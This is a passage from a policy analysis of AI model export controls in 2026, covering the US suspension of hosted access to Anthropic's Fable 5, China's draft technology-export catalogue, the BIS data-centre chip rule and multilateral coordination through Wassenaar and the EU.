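The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a controlled release just because laborious extraction is possible. The comparison is imperfect because distillation copies a model's abilities without recovering its weights. But it shows that control under the regulations depends on what the exporter hands over, even when a clever recipient could do more with it.

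The essay also suggests, less convincingly, that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software because Fable 5 was so widely available. But Anthropic's customers never received a copy of the model that they could pass on.

The January 2025 rule would have let the Indian hospital in the earlier example use the model through an API. Under the June order, both that hospital and one in France would have lost API access. An American hospital would have lost it too, because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones.

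### The bill and the lawsuit

Congress was already considering whether to give BIS power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's tracker page for the bill. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act. It defines the term as access by a foreign person to a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is physically located, if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

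This definition would fit the June order quite well. It depends on the user's nationality and on the user being in a different place from the server, so it could cover a Canadian in Boston who uses a model hosted in Virginia. It contains no technical threshold and lets the Secretary judge the danger. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

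Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote access. Their reading is reasonable, but a bill that only one chamber has passed is modest evidence of what a 2018 statute means, and members may vote for a bill just to remove doubt. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, where PolicySoup's tracker page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it in August 2026. There are no reports of a Senate vote since then. The November rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) concerns remote access to chips and servers, so it does not settle the question for models.

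Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. Anthropic did not join the case.

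Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also cited a law on emergency economic powers, which bars the President from using those powers to restrict "informational materials" and so might protect a model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this second argument plausible, but Commerce based its order on the Export Control Reform Act, which contains no such limit.

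No ruling or dismissal had become public by early December 2026. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so it could argue that the judge had nothing left to stop. Legion could answer that Commerce had openly reserved the right to issue such an order again. For now, the legal status of hosted access rests on three old BIS opinions and a withdrawn letter that contradicts them.

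### Speed against published rules

The government's supporters said it needed to act quickly on a specific threat. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the weakness. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused. The letter got the models offline the same evening, whereas a new regulation could have taken months.

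*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless) presents an export lawyer's account of the legal side of this case. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and they exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, but he wanted that decision to depend on outside testing, with protection against arbitrary or political use of the power.

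Anthropic disputed how serious the threat was. It tested several less capable models, including one with open weights, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. If Anthropic was right, the order kept almost nothing from a foreign intelligence service, which could have downloaded the open-weight model instead. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published the evidence needed to check it.

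This secrecy was one of the critics' main objections. Just Security argued that the government should publish guidance on what the threat is, how to remove it and how likely other models are to have the same problem. Without such guidance, another developer could not tell whether its own model would face a similar order. The House members asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria Commerce would use to restore access.

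Critics also suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as vindication. This history doesn't prove a political motive, since a government can have a real security concern as well as a grudge, but it does show why a rule that applied to every developer would have been easier to trust.

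Anthropic was the only developer to receive a licence order, but others faced less formal pressure. After a government request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to customers with official approval. Axios reports that the company called such reviews unsustainable.

The executive order of 2 June was supposed to supply the missing test. According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), the government's benchmarks were "almost certainly not complete" when Lutnick acted ten days later, and the letter was somewhat inconsistent with the administration's own plan. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish them under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Every developer would then know the threshold, and officials could still move faster than they do with a permanent entry.

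### What allied users lost

The first letter contained no exceptions for allies, so Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. The institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and was one of the few independent bodies that could have judged how much the reported weakness mattered.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop mid-task. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Most had no contractual remedy, because the supplier was obeying the law. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The exemptions of 26 June then went to American organisations, while foreign partners were still waiting.

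Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the episode established that a government can withdraw a hosted model by administrative order, without notice and regardless of alliances. They doubt that the practice will stay confined to one company or one administration. They also worry that when access is restored selectively, the United States could ask for something in return, such as limits on cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted terms of this kind as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

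The situation has been compared with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because it could never be completely sure of American assurances.

The comparison with navigation systems helps explain why allies might want their own models, but it is less helpful in explaining how they would get them. A navigation system remains useful for many years, whereas a leading AI model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that training a single frontier model in late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion, and estimates that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. They conclude that most states should not try to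 compete at that level.

The immediate damage was also limited. The shutdown lasted 18 days, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models or its competitors' models. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that basic security failings, such as unpatched systems, still account for most successful intrusions, so losing the best model for a few weeks does not leave a country defenceless. They expect the risk from losing access to grow as models improve.

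Their main practical advice is to negotiate guaranteed access and to build domestic data centres that can run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure. They estimate that such data centres would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also recommend keeping lawfully obtained copies of weights, because reports in July suggested that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open models as well. A government that holds the weights can keep using them after an order like the one of 12 June. Cutting off hosted access gave US allies a stronger reason to want copies of weights, which are much harder to control.

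## The Chinese and American rules of autumn 2026

The strongest open-weight models of summer 2026 came from China, and foreign governments could download and keep them. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI technology, using the same figure of 10^26 operations that BIS had used for weights. About five weeks later BIS deleted its own control on weights and introduced a rule about who may use American chips in foreign data centres.

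### How the Chinese draft defines a restricted model

China publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly proposed adding 40 entries. They would ban exports of 14 of these technologies and require a licence for the other 26. Of the 40 entries, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

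The announcement leaves the technical details to an annex. According to Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine South Wind Window, the core technologies of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of these tests:

- **Compute.** It took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, presumably in training.
- **Size.** It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
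- **Rank.** Its capabilities are among the ten best in the world.

The compute test may not catch many Chinese models. The estimates given earlier put Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at perhaps 2.3 × 10^25 operations in pre-training, less than a quarter of the threshold. Chinese models meet the size test more easily, because the largest ones are sparse. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so it meets the size test but falls far below the compute threshold. A dense model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it meets the compute test but not the size test.

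*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models above 2 trillion parameters. Rong adds ERNIE 5.0, a closed-weight model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten, so it would meet the rank test instead.

A fixed threshold's main problem is that it goes out of date, and ranking models is a reasonable answer. A model drops off the list once ten others are better, with no need to amend a regulation. But developers would need to know whose ranking counts, since a model can be tenth on one benchmark and twentieth on another. An exporter's legal position would also depend on what its competitors release or withdraw. A company could sign a contract to install its model abroad while the model is ranked eleventh, then find that it needs a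 licence because a rival has withdrawn a better model.

The draft also includes tests based on training data. A model trained on China's "important data" and then offered as a service would need a licence, and the ministries would prohibit exports of a model trained on "core data", the more sensitive category in Chinese data law. Neither test depends on how capable the model is. The ministries are presumably worried that a foreign recipient could extract secrets from the model, which is possible with small models as well as large ones.

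The draft sets performance thresholds for agents. One covers planning technology that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 per cent accuracy in dividing the work and a 90 per cent success rate on each subtask. An agent that just met this threshold would finish a whole chain only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20) if failures were independent and it never retried, so the threshold is lower than it sounds. Others cover systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or that choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90 per cent of the time. These measures are closer to what governments worry about than an operation count is. But whether a system meets them depends heavily on the test tasks, because an agent that can plan 20 steps of office work may fail at 20 steps of a network attack.

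The ministries would prohibit exports of agents that reach a high performance level and mainly serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work in China. This is a kind of end-use test, but it depends on how the technology is already used in China, whereas American catch-all clauses depend on what the foreign recipient will do with it.

Two entries are about cyberattacks. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Naming the dangerous ability avoids the need for a proxy such as compute. This approach works well enough for a specialised tool, but a general-purpose model that writes software can usually look for flaws in it too. If the vulnerability entry covered every such model, the size and rank tests would be almost redundant.

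### What would count as an export

In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), a question-and-answer session on the draft, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the deciding question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. The answers sort the usual ways of supplying a model abroad as follows:

| How a Chinese company supplies a restricted model or its technology | Treatment under the draft |
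|---|---|
| Through an API, an app, a website or hosted business software | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| By releasing it as open source | Automatic licence |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| By installing it locally abroad in other cases | Ordinary licence |

Technology already in the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, is also outside the controls. With an automatic licence, the exporter files its details and can export more or less at once. The spokesperson also promised automatic licences for chip production abroad, work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources.

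Suppose the Indian hospital in the earlier example wants a Chinese model. It can still download Kimi K3, because Moonshot has already published the weights, and it can use ERNIE 5.0 over the internet. If it wants to run ERNIE 5.0 on its own servers to keep patient records on site, the developer would need an ordinary licence. The developer would not need one for a small version that runs on doctors' laptops. It is unclear whether a medium-sized version on a single hospital server would need one, because "lightweight" and "local deployment" overlap.

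This treatment of hosted access is much clearer than American law, where the dispute over the June order to Anthropic left the question open. It also suits Chinese companies, because they can keep selling access to foreign customers while the weights stay on machines they control.

China's October draft would treat open release more generously than some observers expected. In a podcast earlier in the year, Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls. It described Beijing as moving to restrict the spread of open models. Under the draft, companies keep the right to publish, but a first release of restricted technology counts as an export and needs the automatic licence. American developers need no licence to publish weights.

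The difference matters for control because, once the licensing system exists, the Chinese government would know about a planned release in advance and could stop granting the licence automatically if it became worried about a particular model. A similar system in the United States would face the First Amendment problems described earlier. The argument that American limits on publication would be pointless because Chinese companies could keep publishing therefore depends on a Chinese policy that Beijing could change.

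The draft serves at least two purposes. The spokesperson cited keeping AI under human control and preventing criminals or other non-state groups from getting tools to attack critical systems. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) put more weight on preventing the outflow of core technology. A ban on exporting malicious-code technology fits the security purpose, but a licence requirement for any model in the world's top ten, combined with free access through an API, fits the goal of retaining core technology at least as well as it fits security, because a foreign attacker can use the API too.

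### The registration duty and the state of the draft

From the day the announcement came out until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with the commerce ministry. This includes exports that had begun but were not finished on 16 October. The exporter decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, then reports the parties, the destination country, the technology's intended use and the value of the deal.

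Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice, similar to a BIS is-informed letter. Registration is much lighter than licensing, since the announcement describes no approval step. For now, it is also the only duty the announcement places on exporters of the 14 technologies on the proposed prohibited list.

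The duty to register a change of ownership addresses a case that ordinary export controls easily miss. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and used foreign-investment law to block the purchase in April 2026, after the people and the technology had already left China. In August Manus said it was independent again. Rong argues that the case pushed the government to specify in advance which technologies it regards as national assets.

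The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, including on the thresholds. There were no reports of a final version by early December 2026. According to the American law firm Covington (2023), one earlier revision took a year, from a draft in December 2022 to the final catalogue in December 2023. That revision shortened the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, so a listing is not necessarily permanent. The spokesperson has promised to remove AI technologies when they are no longer advanced.

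### The American rule on data centres

The American rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November, with comments open for another 60 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export regulations, but according to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one and directed the work. The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", because a presidential order had changed the official term.

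The new section 744.24(a)(1) covers advanced chips and related items that already needed a licence for China. An exporter now also needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company based in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. Access can be "direct or indirect", which should cover a Chinese customer that rents through a reseller. Officials review applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial.

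"Significant" is defined by a numerical limit on the computing power supplied. The Bureau of Industry and Security aimed the limit at the level that "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models", so smaller customers can rent chips as before. The limit gives large customers a reason to spread their work over several providers. Splitting the work is awkward when training one big model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but easy when running many copies of a finished model. How well the limit works will depend partly on whether providers can find out what their customers rent elsewhere.

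The rule is much stricter than the policy statement of May 2025, under which a licence might be needed only if somebody knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. In the earlier example, a Malaysian cloud provider rents American chips to a Chinese online shop. If the shop trains a large general-purpose language model, the provider's chip supplier now needs a licence once it knows about the arrangement, even if nobody involved has ties to the Chinese military. The supplier only has to know where the shop is based and roughly how much computing power it will get, which is easier to establish than how the finished model will be used.

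If the shop uses the chips to recommend products, no licence is needed, because BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems" such as those of online retailers and social media companies. This matters most for firms like ByteDance, which relies on recommendation for its video feeds and rents a lot of capacity in Malaysia. The exemption will be hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos in the morning and train a chatbot in the afternoon, and the operator may see only how heavily they are used. The rule leaves data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership.

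If a data centre starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company after its chips arrive, even a year later, the owner or operator must then obtain a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily take back chips already in Johor, but it can refuse to let the operator buy the next generation.

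BIS also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees an unacceptable risk that buyers there will divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS describes no such exemption from the end-use rule, so these companies would still need a licence to rent significant capacity to ByteDance for training chatbots.

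The diffusion rule had put all five countries in its middle group, which was subject to chip quotas. They now face a licence requirement but no published quota, while most other countries in that group face neither. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This puts pressure on governments as well as companies, since a country can lose easy access to chips because of what its data centres do.

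The rule also makes it harder for designers in countries under chip restrictions to have advanced chips made abroad. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled, and BIS now accepts fewer ways to show otherwise. Without these limits, a Chinese company that could no longer rent American chips might order its own design from a factory in a third country.

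### Controlling remote use through the chips

BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, which are physical goods that cross a border, and made the requirement depend on who will use them remotely. It therefore did not need to decide whether using a computer over the internet is an export, which is the hardest question about the June order to Anthropic. The rule also does not depend on the Remote Access Security Act.

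The legal argument is weaker for chips already in place. BIS treats taking on a new Chinese customer as an in-country transfer that requires a licence, even though the machines stay in the same racks under the same owner. That fits the regulations' definition of a transfer, but an operator could argue that it remains the user and only sells a service, much as BIS told cloud companies in its older opinions.

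The rule combines a technical limit with an end-user test, much as the 1996 computer controls did for buyers in China and Russia. Because the test is based on where the buyer is headquartered, the seller no longer has to judge whether the buyer is really civilian. But the rule may require a licence for a harmless Chinese game studio and not for a hostile group with a company in Dubai.

The rule works through exported chips, which leaves some gaps. It does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in the United States, because an American data centre that buys its chips at home exports nothing. In January 2025 BIS said that it would restrict API access and inference at data centres abroad only if equivalent limits applied to American ones. Under the new rule, however, an operator in Brazil may need a licence for a customer that an operator in Texas can accept freely. One explanation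 is that American authorities can inspect a data centre in Texas, or send it a court order, much more easily than one abroad.

It is less clear whether the rule covers hosted models. A Chinese company that buys millions of answers a day from an American model uses a lot of computing power, and "indirect access" could include this. But BIS presents the rule as one about remote access to chips and servers, so it probably had rented hardware in mind. A developer that runs its models in Singapore and has very large Chinese customers would be wise to ask BIS first.

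### What is left of the American control on weights

In the same document BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule, which it said "has never been enforced". This removed both the worldwide licence requirement and ECCN 4E091. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to models that met the test in that entry, so a company in Abu Dhabi no longer has to worry that the chips used in training bring its model under American jurisdiction.

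This changed little in practice. BIS could still pursue a developer that sent a covered model abroad without a licence before 19 November 2026, since repealing a rule does not usually excuse earlier violations. But officials seem very unlikely to do so after telling companies for 18 months that they would not enforce the rule.

The American control list no longer has an entry specific to model weights. Exporters of unpublished weights are still subject to the same end-use and end-user rules as during the period of non-enforcement, however much compute the model took to train.

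Commerce can also still restrict a single model by letter, as it did in June. The removal of ECCN 4E091 makes that power more important, because developers can no longer check a published rule in advance to see which weights the government considers too dangerous to export.

### The Chinese draft beside ECCN 4E091

The United States abandoned a threshold of 10^26 operations about a month after China proposed one. The two controls are more similar than their politics would suggest, but they differ in what an exporter must measure and how far abroad they apply.

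| Point | ECCN 4E091 and its related rules | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In the regulations from January 2025 to November 2026, never enforced | Draft, with a registration duty already in force |
| What it covers | Weights | "Core technologies" of large models, as well as agents, clusters and information processing |
| Training compute | 10^26 operations | 10^26 floating-point operations |
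| Other tests | None | Size, world rank and sensitive training data |
| Published models | Outside the EAR | Outside the controls once public, with an automatic licence for a new release |
| Hosted access | No new restriction | Outside the controls |
| The developer's own servers abroad | Licence exception in most countries, with security conditions | Automatic licence available |
| Recipients | Favoured companies from 18 foreign destinations | No list of countries, but easier terms for some cooperation |
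| Models trained abroad | Covered if trained on controlled chips | Covered only if technology leaves China |

The phrase "core technologies" could make the Chinese control broader. BIS had excluded source code and descriptions of a model's architecture, but under the Chinese draft an unpublished training method might need a licence even if nobody sends the finished weights. Controlling methods makes some sense, because a competent foreign laboratory with enough chips could use one to build its own model. Such a control is also harder to apply, because people could describe a method to someone abroad in conversation, and officials would have to decide which details of a model are "core".

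GPT-5 shows how the triggers differ. It fell below the American threshold, although Grok 4, which scored lower, met it. Under the Chinese criteria, GPT-5 would almost certainly have needed a licence when it came out in August 2025, because it was among the ten best models in the world. It would no longer have needed one under the rank test once ten better models existed. Counting places in a ranking is cruder than BIS's method of raising its threshold, which depended on a hypothetical training run, but it is much easier, provided the ministry names the ranking.

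The American control was stricter about what happened to weights after export, because its licence exception set security conditions for the facility that stored them. The Chinese spokesperson described the risk in a company's own cloud abroad as "relatively controllable", but did not mention any security standard. If China adopts the draft in this form, a Chinese developer could get an automatic licence to put its best closed model in a poorly secured foreign data centre. The company would have good commercial reasons to protect the weights, as American developers do, but the licence would not require it to.

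American officials would also have treated allies differently from everyone else, which caused much of the anger in Poland and elsewhere. The Chinese spokesperson said that the revision was not aimed at any country, and promised extra help with exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a body that China supports, when they need technology for training, sharing or drafting common rules. Favouring an organisation's members can have much the same effect as listing favoured countries, although this preference covers only certain kinds of cooperation.

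Neither control would have stopped a dangerous user from opening an account with a hosted model. Both based the licence requirement on the model's technical features, regardless of who wanted the model. The Chinese registration form does include the intended use, so an official could tell the Indian hospital from the military laboratory, at least if the exporter knew the actual use and reported it honestly.

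## How groups of states share export controls, 1996 to 2026

The United States and China each acted alone in writing their controls on AI models. A buyer refused in one country can often find a supplier in another, so exporting states have long tried to coordinate. For civilian items with military uses, they do this mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agreed the limits on computers and encryption described earlier. Russia is a member and can block any change to the common list. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western members have increasingly adopted matching controls outside the arrangement.

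### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee in which any member could block another's sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc. CoCom closed in March 1994, and 33 states, including Russia, founded Wassenaar in 1996 without a veto over each other's sales. Wassenaar now has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, India and every EU country except Cyprus. China, Taiwan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not members.

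Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), members adopt a common list of items by consensus, so a single objection can block a new entry. Admitting a new member also requires consensus. Each state writes the list into its own law and handles its own licence applications. Whether to approve a sale is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". SIPRI notes that the list and guidelines bind members politically but not legally.

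Members do tell each other about some of the licences they refuse. Suppose France refuses to let a company in Malaysia buy a listed item, and the company asks a Japanese supplier instead. What Japan learns depends on which part of the list the item is on:

- **The ordinary dual-use list.** France reports its refusals twice a year as totals. These show the item, the destination country and the reason, but need not name the buyer. Japan could approve the sale without knowing that France had refused the same company.
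- **The Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists.** France reports the refusal individually within 60 days, with the buyer's name and the stated end use. Japan may still approve the sale. If it does so within three years of the refusal, it must tell the other members no more than 60 days later.

A late notice is somewhat useful for a machine tool, which takes months to build and needs spare parts afterwards, but would be nearly useless for model weights. The notices also cover only refusals to buyers in non-member states. India joined in 2017, so the United States could refuse to send weights to the Indian military laboratory in the earlier example without having to tell the other members.

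The three regimes for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology also adopted catch-all clauses in the early 2000s, and they have a stronger "no-undercut" rule. A member should consult the state that refused a sale before it approves an essentially identical one. The member can still approve the sale, but the state that refused has a chance to explain what it knows about the buyer before the item ships.

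| Arrangement | What a member should do when another has refused an essentially identical sale |
|---|---|
| Wassenaar, ordinary dual-use list | Nothing |
| Wassenaar, Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Notify the other members after approving |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, Missile Technology Control Regime, Australia Group | Consult the state that refused before approving |
| European Union | Consult before deciding, and explain an approval to the other states and the Commission |

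The difference probably reflects how much the members agree. Almost every government in these groups wants to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they have never agreed as much on who should be able to buy fast computers. Wassenaar's founding text says that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states.

### What Russia's membership has blocked

The EU has acknowledged since early 2024 that geopolitical tensions make it harder for the regimes to add new items, including emerging technologies, according to its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Wassenaar's other members cannot easily remove Russia, because Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member and Russia would not vote for its own removal, according to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024). Russia values its seat partly because it can veto proposals that might harm its economic or security interests, according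 to the same analysis.

The members nevertheless continue to update the list. In December 2024 they added controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders used in advanced 3D printing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's statement that year. A year later they revised entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new entry for quantum computers or AI. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no reports of its outcome had appeared by 5 December.

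Members can therefore maintain an old list, and even extend it a little, but they struggle to add the technologies that matter most to the current rivalry between states. Outsiders cannot tell exactly how much of this deadlock Russia caused, because the deliberations are confidential and another member may have objected to some of the same proposals.

Two of the other regimes are functioning less well. The Missile Technology Control Regime held no plenary meeting in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair, and nine EU countries are still waiting for admission. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also struggled to agree on a chair for 2026, before choosing Argentina to serve until the end of the year. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, met in Sydney as planned. A control on models that help people make biological weapons might be more likely to be adopted there, although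 it would not cover most military uses of AI.

Adding model weights to the Wassenaar list would require the consent of Russia, one of the countries the entry would be meant to keep the weights from. The entry would not bind Chinese developers, and since Wassenaar exempts technology and software in the public domain, it would not cover open weights.

Losing Wassenaar as a place to make new rules is still a disadvantage. Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, calls its lists "a global standard" in *General Debate Statement*. Governments outside the arrangement can copy them freely, and the secretariat holds regular talks with 45 partner countries. When a few allies agree on a control among themselves, they have no comparable group of outside governments already paying attention.

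### Matching controls without a common vote

At a meeting in January 2024, American and European officials discussed going ahead without Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes this idea as either excluding Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or continuing without it. Governments instead left the arrangement unchanged and passed similar national laws at about the same time.

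Quantum computers are the clearest case of states sharing export controls. Britain, Canada, France and Spain all began to control those with 34 or more qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) if the error rate was low enough. The United States set the same threshold in a rule of 6 September 2024, which also covered chipmaking equipment, 3D printing and a transistor design for the most advanced chips. The Netherlands expanded its controls on chipmaking equipment the next day, and Japan expanded its controls on chips and quantum computing the day after. Finland and Norway followed within a month.

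The governments gave little public explanation for the number 34, a weakness it shares with 10^26. But they showed that several states can adopt the same technical threshold without a treaty or a unanimous vote. A capability-keyed control is fairly easy to copy because a parliament or ministry can put the same number into its own law. Matching a catch-all clause takes more work, since officials in different countries also have to judge suspicious buyers similarly.

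The American rule gave other governments a reason to join. It required a licence to send the newly listed items to any country, but License Exception Implemented Export Controls exempted exports to countries with an equivalent control. BIS keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items. An American company can ship a listed quantum computer to a university in a qualifying country without a licence. The university would need its own government's permission to send the machine elsewhere, so the United States can rely to some extent on that government's controls.

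After the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to adopt controls in 2023. The Dutch controls were especially important because the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips. In September 2024, the Netherlands extended its controls to two older ASML machines that had needed an American licence for some sales, which let ASML apply to the Dutch government instead. This gives allies a reason to match American controls, even if they would have preferred to sell the machines.

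States that match each other's export controls can still have different rules. Reiners (2026) reports in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that ASML still services machines already in China and faces looser restrictions than its American competitors. Each government also keeps its own licensing officials, who can interpret the same rule differently.

### The European list and the problem of speed

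The European Union had particular difficulty because its common list normally follows the decisions of the international regimes. If Russia blocked an item at Wassenaar, the EU could not easily add it to its own list. Several member states responded with national controls, so an exporter might need a licence in one EU country but not in another.

Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* reports that in January 2024 the European Commission suggested using its existing power to amend the EU control list to add items that most regime members supported but a few had blocked. In June 2025 the member states agreed that this was feasible and necessary. On 8 September the Commission moved the national controls into the common list, including those on quantum technology and chipmaking equipment. All 27 member states now apply them, even those that had never passed their own. Individual states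 can still act first, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published an updated collection of their lists in July.

The Commission announced another update in September 2026. The additions include advanced computing chips and equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in chip production, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). They do not include model weights. No state other than the United States and China is known to have put weights on a control list or formally proposed to do so.

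This update also shows how slow the ordinary process is. It brought into EU law decisions that the international regimes made in 2025, including those of Wassenaar's December plenary. The Council and the European Parliament then had two months to object. The final text appeared on 19 November 2026 (AEB, *Check your material master*), more than eleven months after the plenary. Britain planned to update its lists on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

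A year's delay matters little for lasers or ceramics, but it matters more for AI models, because open models trail the best closed ones in cyberattack capability by an estimated four to seven months. If governments listed a level of capability through this process, anyone might be able to download a model at that level before the control took effect. A group that wanted to control weights would need a quicker way to update its list, or an entry whose threshold rose as the best models improved.

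### A coalition drawn up by one state

The diffusion rule of January 2025 was much quicker. BIS alone chose the 18 favoured foreign destinations for License Exception AIA, so neither Russia nor a reluctant ally could delay the list.

The list was only loosely a coalition. The favoured governments had no vote on its membership, the 10^26 threshold or the security conditions, and companies rather than governments made the commitments in return. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a company receiving chips under the exception to certify that it would not pass them to a company based outside the favoured group without BIS's permission. A French company would therefore have needed American approval to sell its chips to a Polish customer, but the rule did not require the French government to approve the sale or even know about the request.

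The September 2024 exception gave other governments better terms. A country qualified by adopting an equivalent control, so its government knew what was required and kept its own licensing role. In the diffusion rule, BIS gave general reasons for its choices but no clear test for how an excluded country could join the list. That helps explain why Poland and other allies objected so strongly in 2025, although many would probably have objected to any limit on their chips.

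BIS did offer the middle group one kind of agreement, under which a country could have doubled its chip quota by giving government-to-government assurances on export controls and technology security. Signing would not have put the country on the favoured list. Even if India had signed, an Indian hospital asking for a copy of a controlled model would still have faced a presumption of denial. BIS withdrew the rule before it was clear whether governments found the offer worthwhile.

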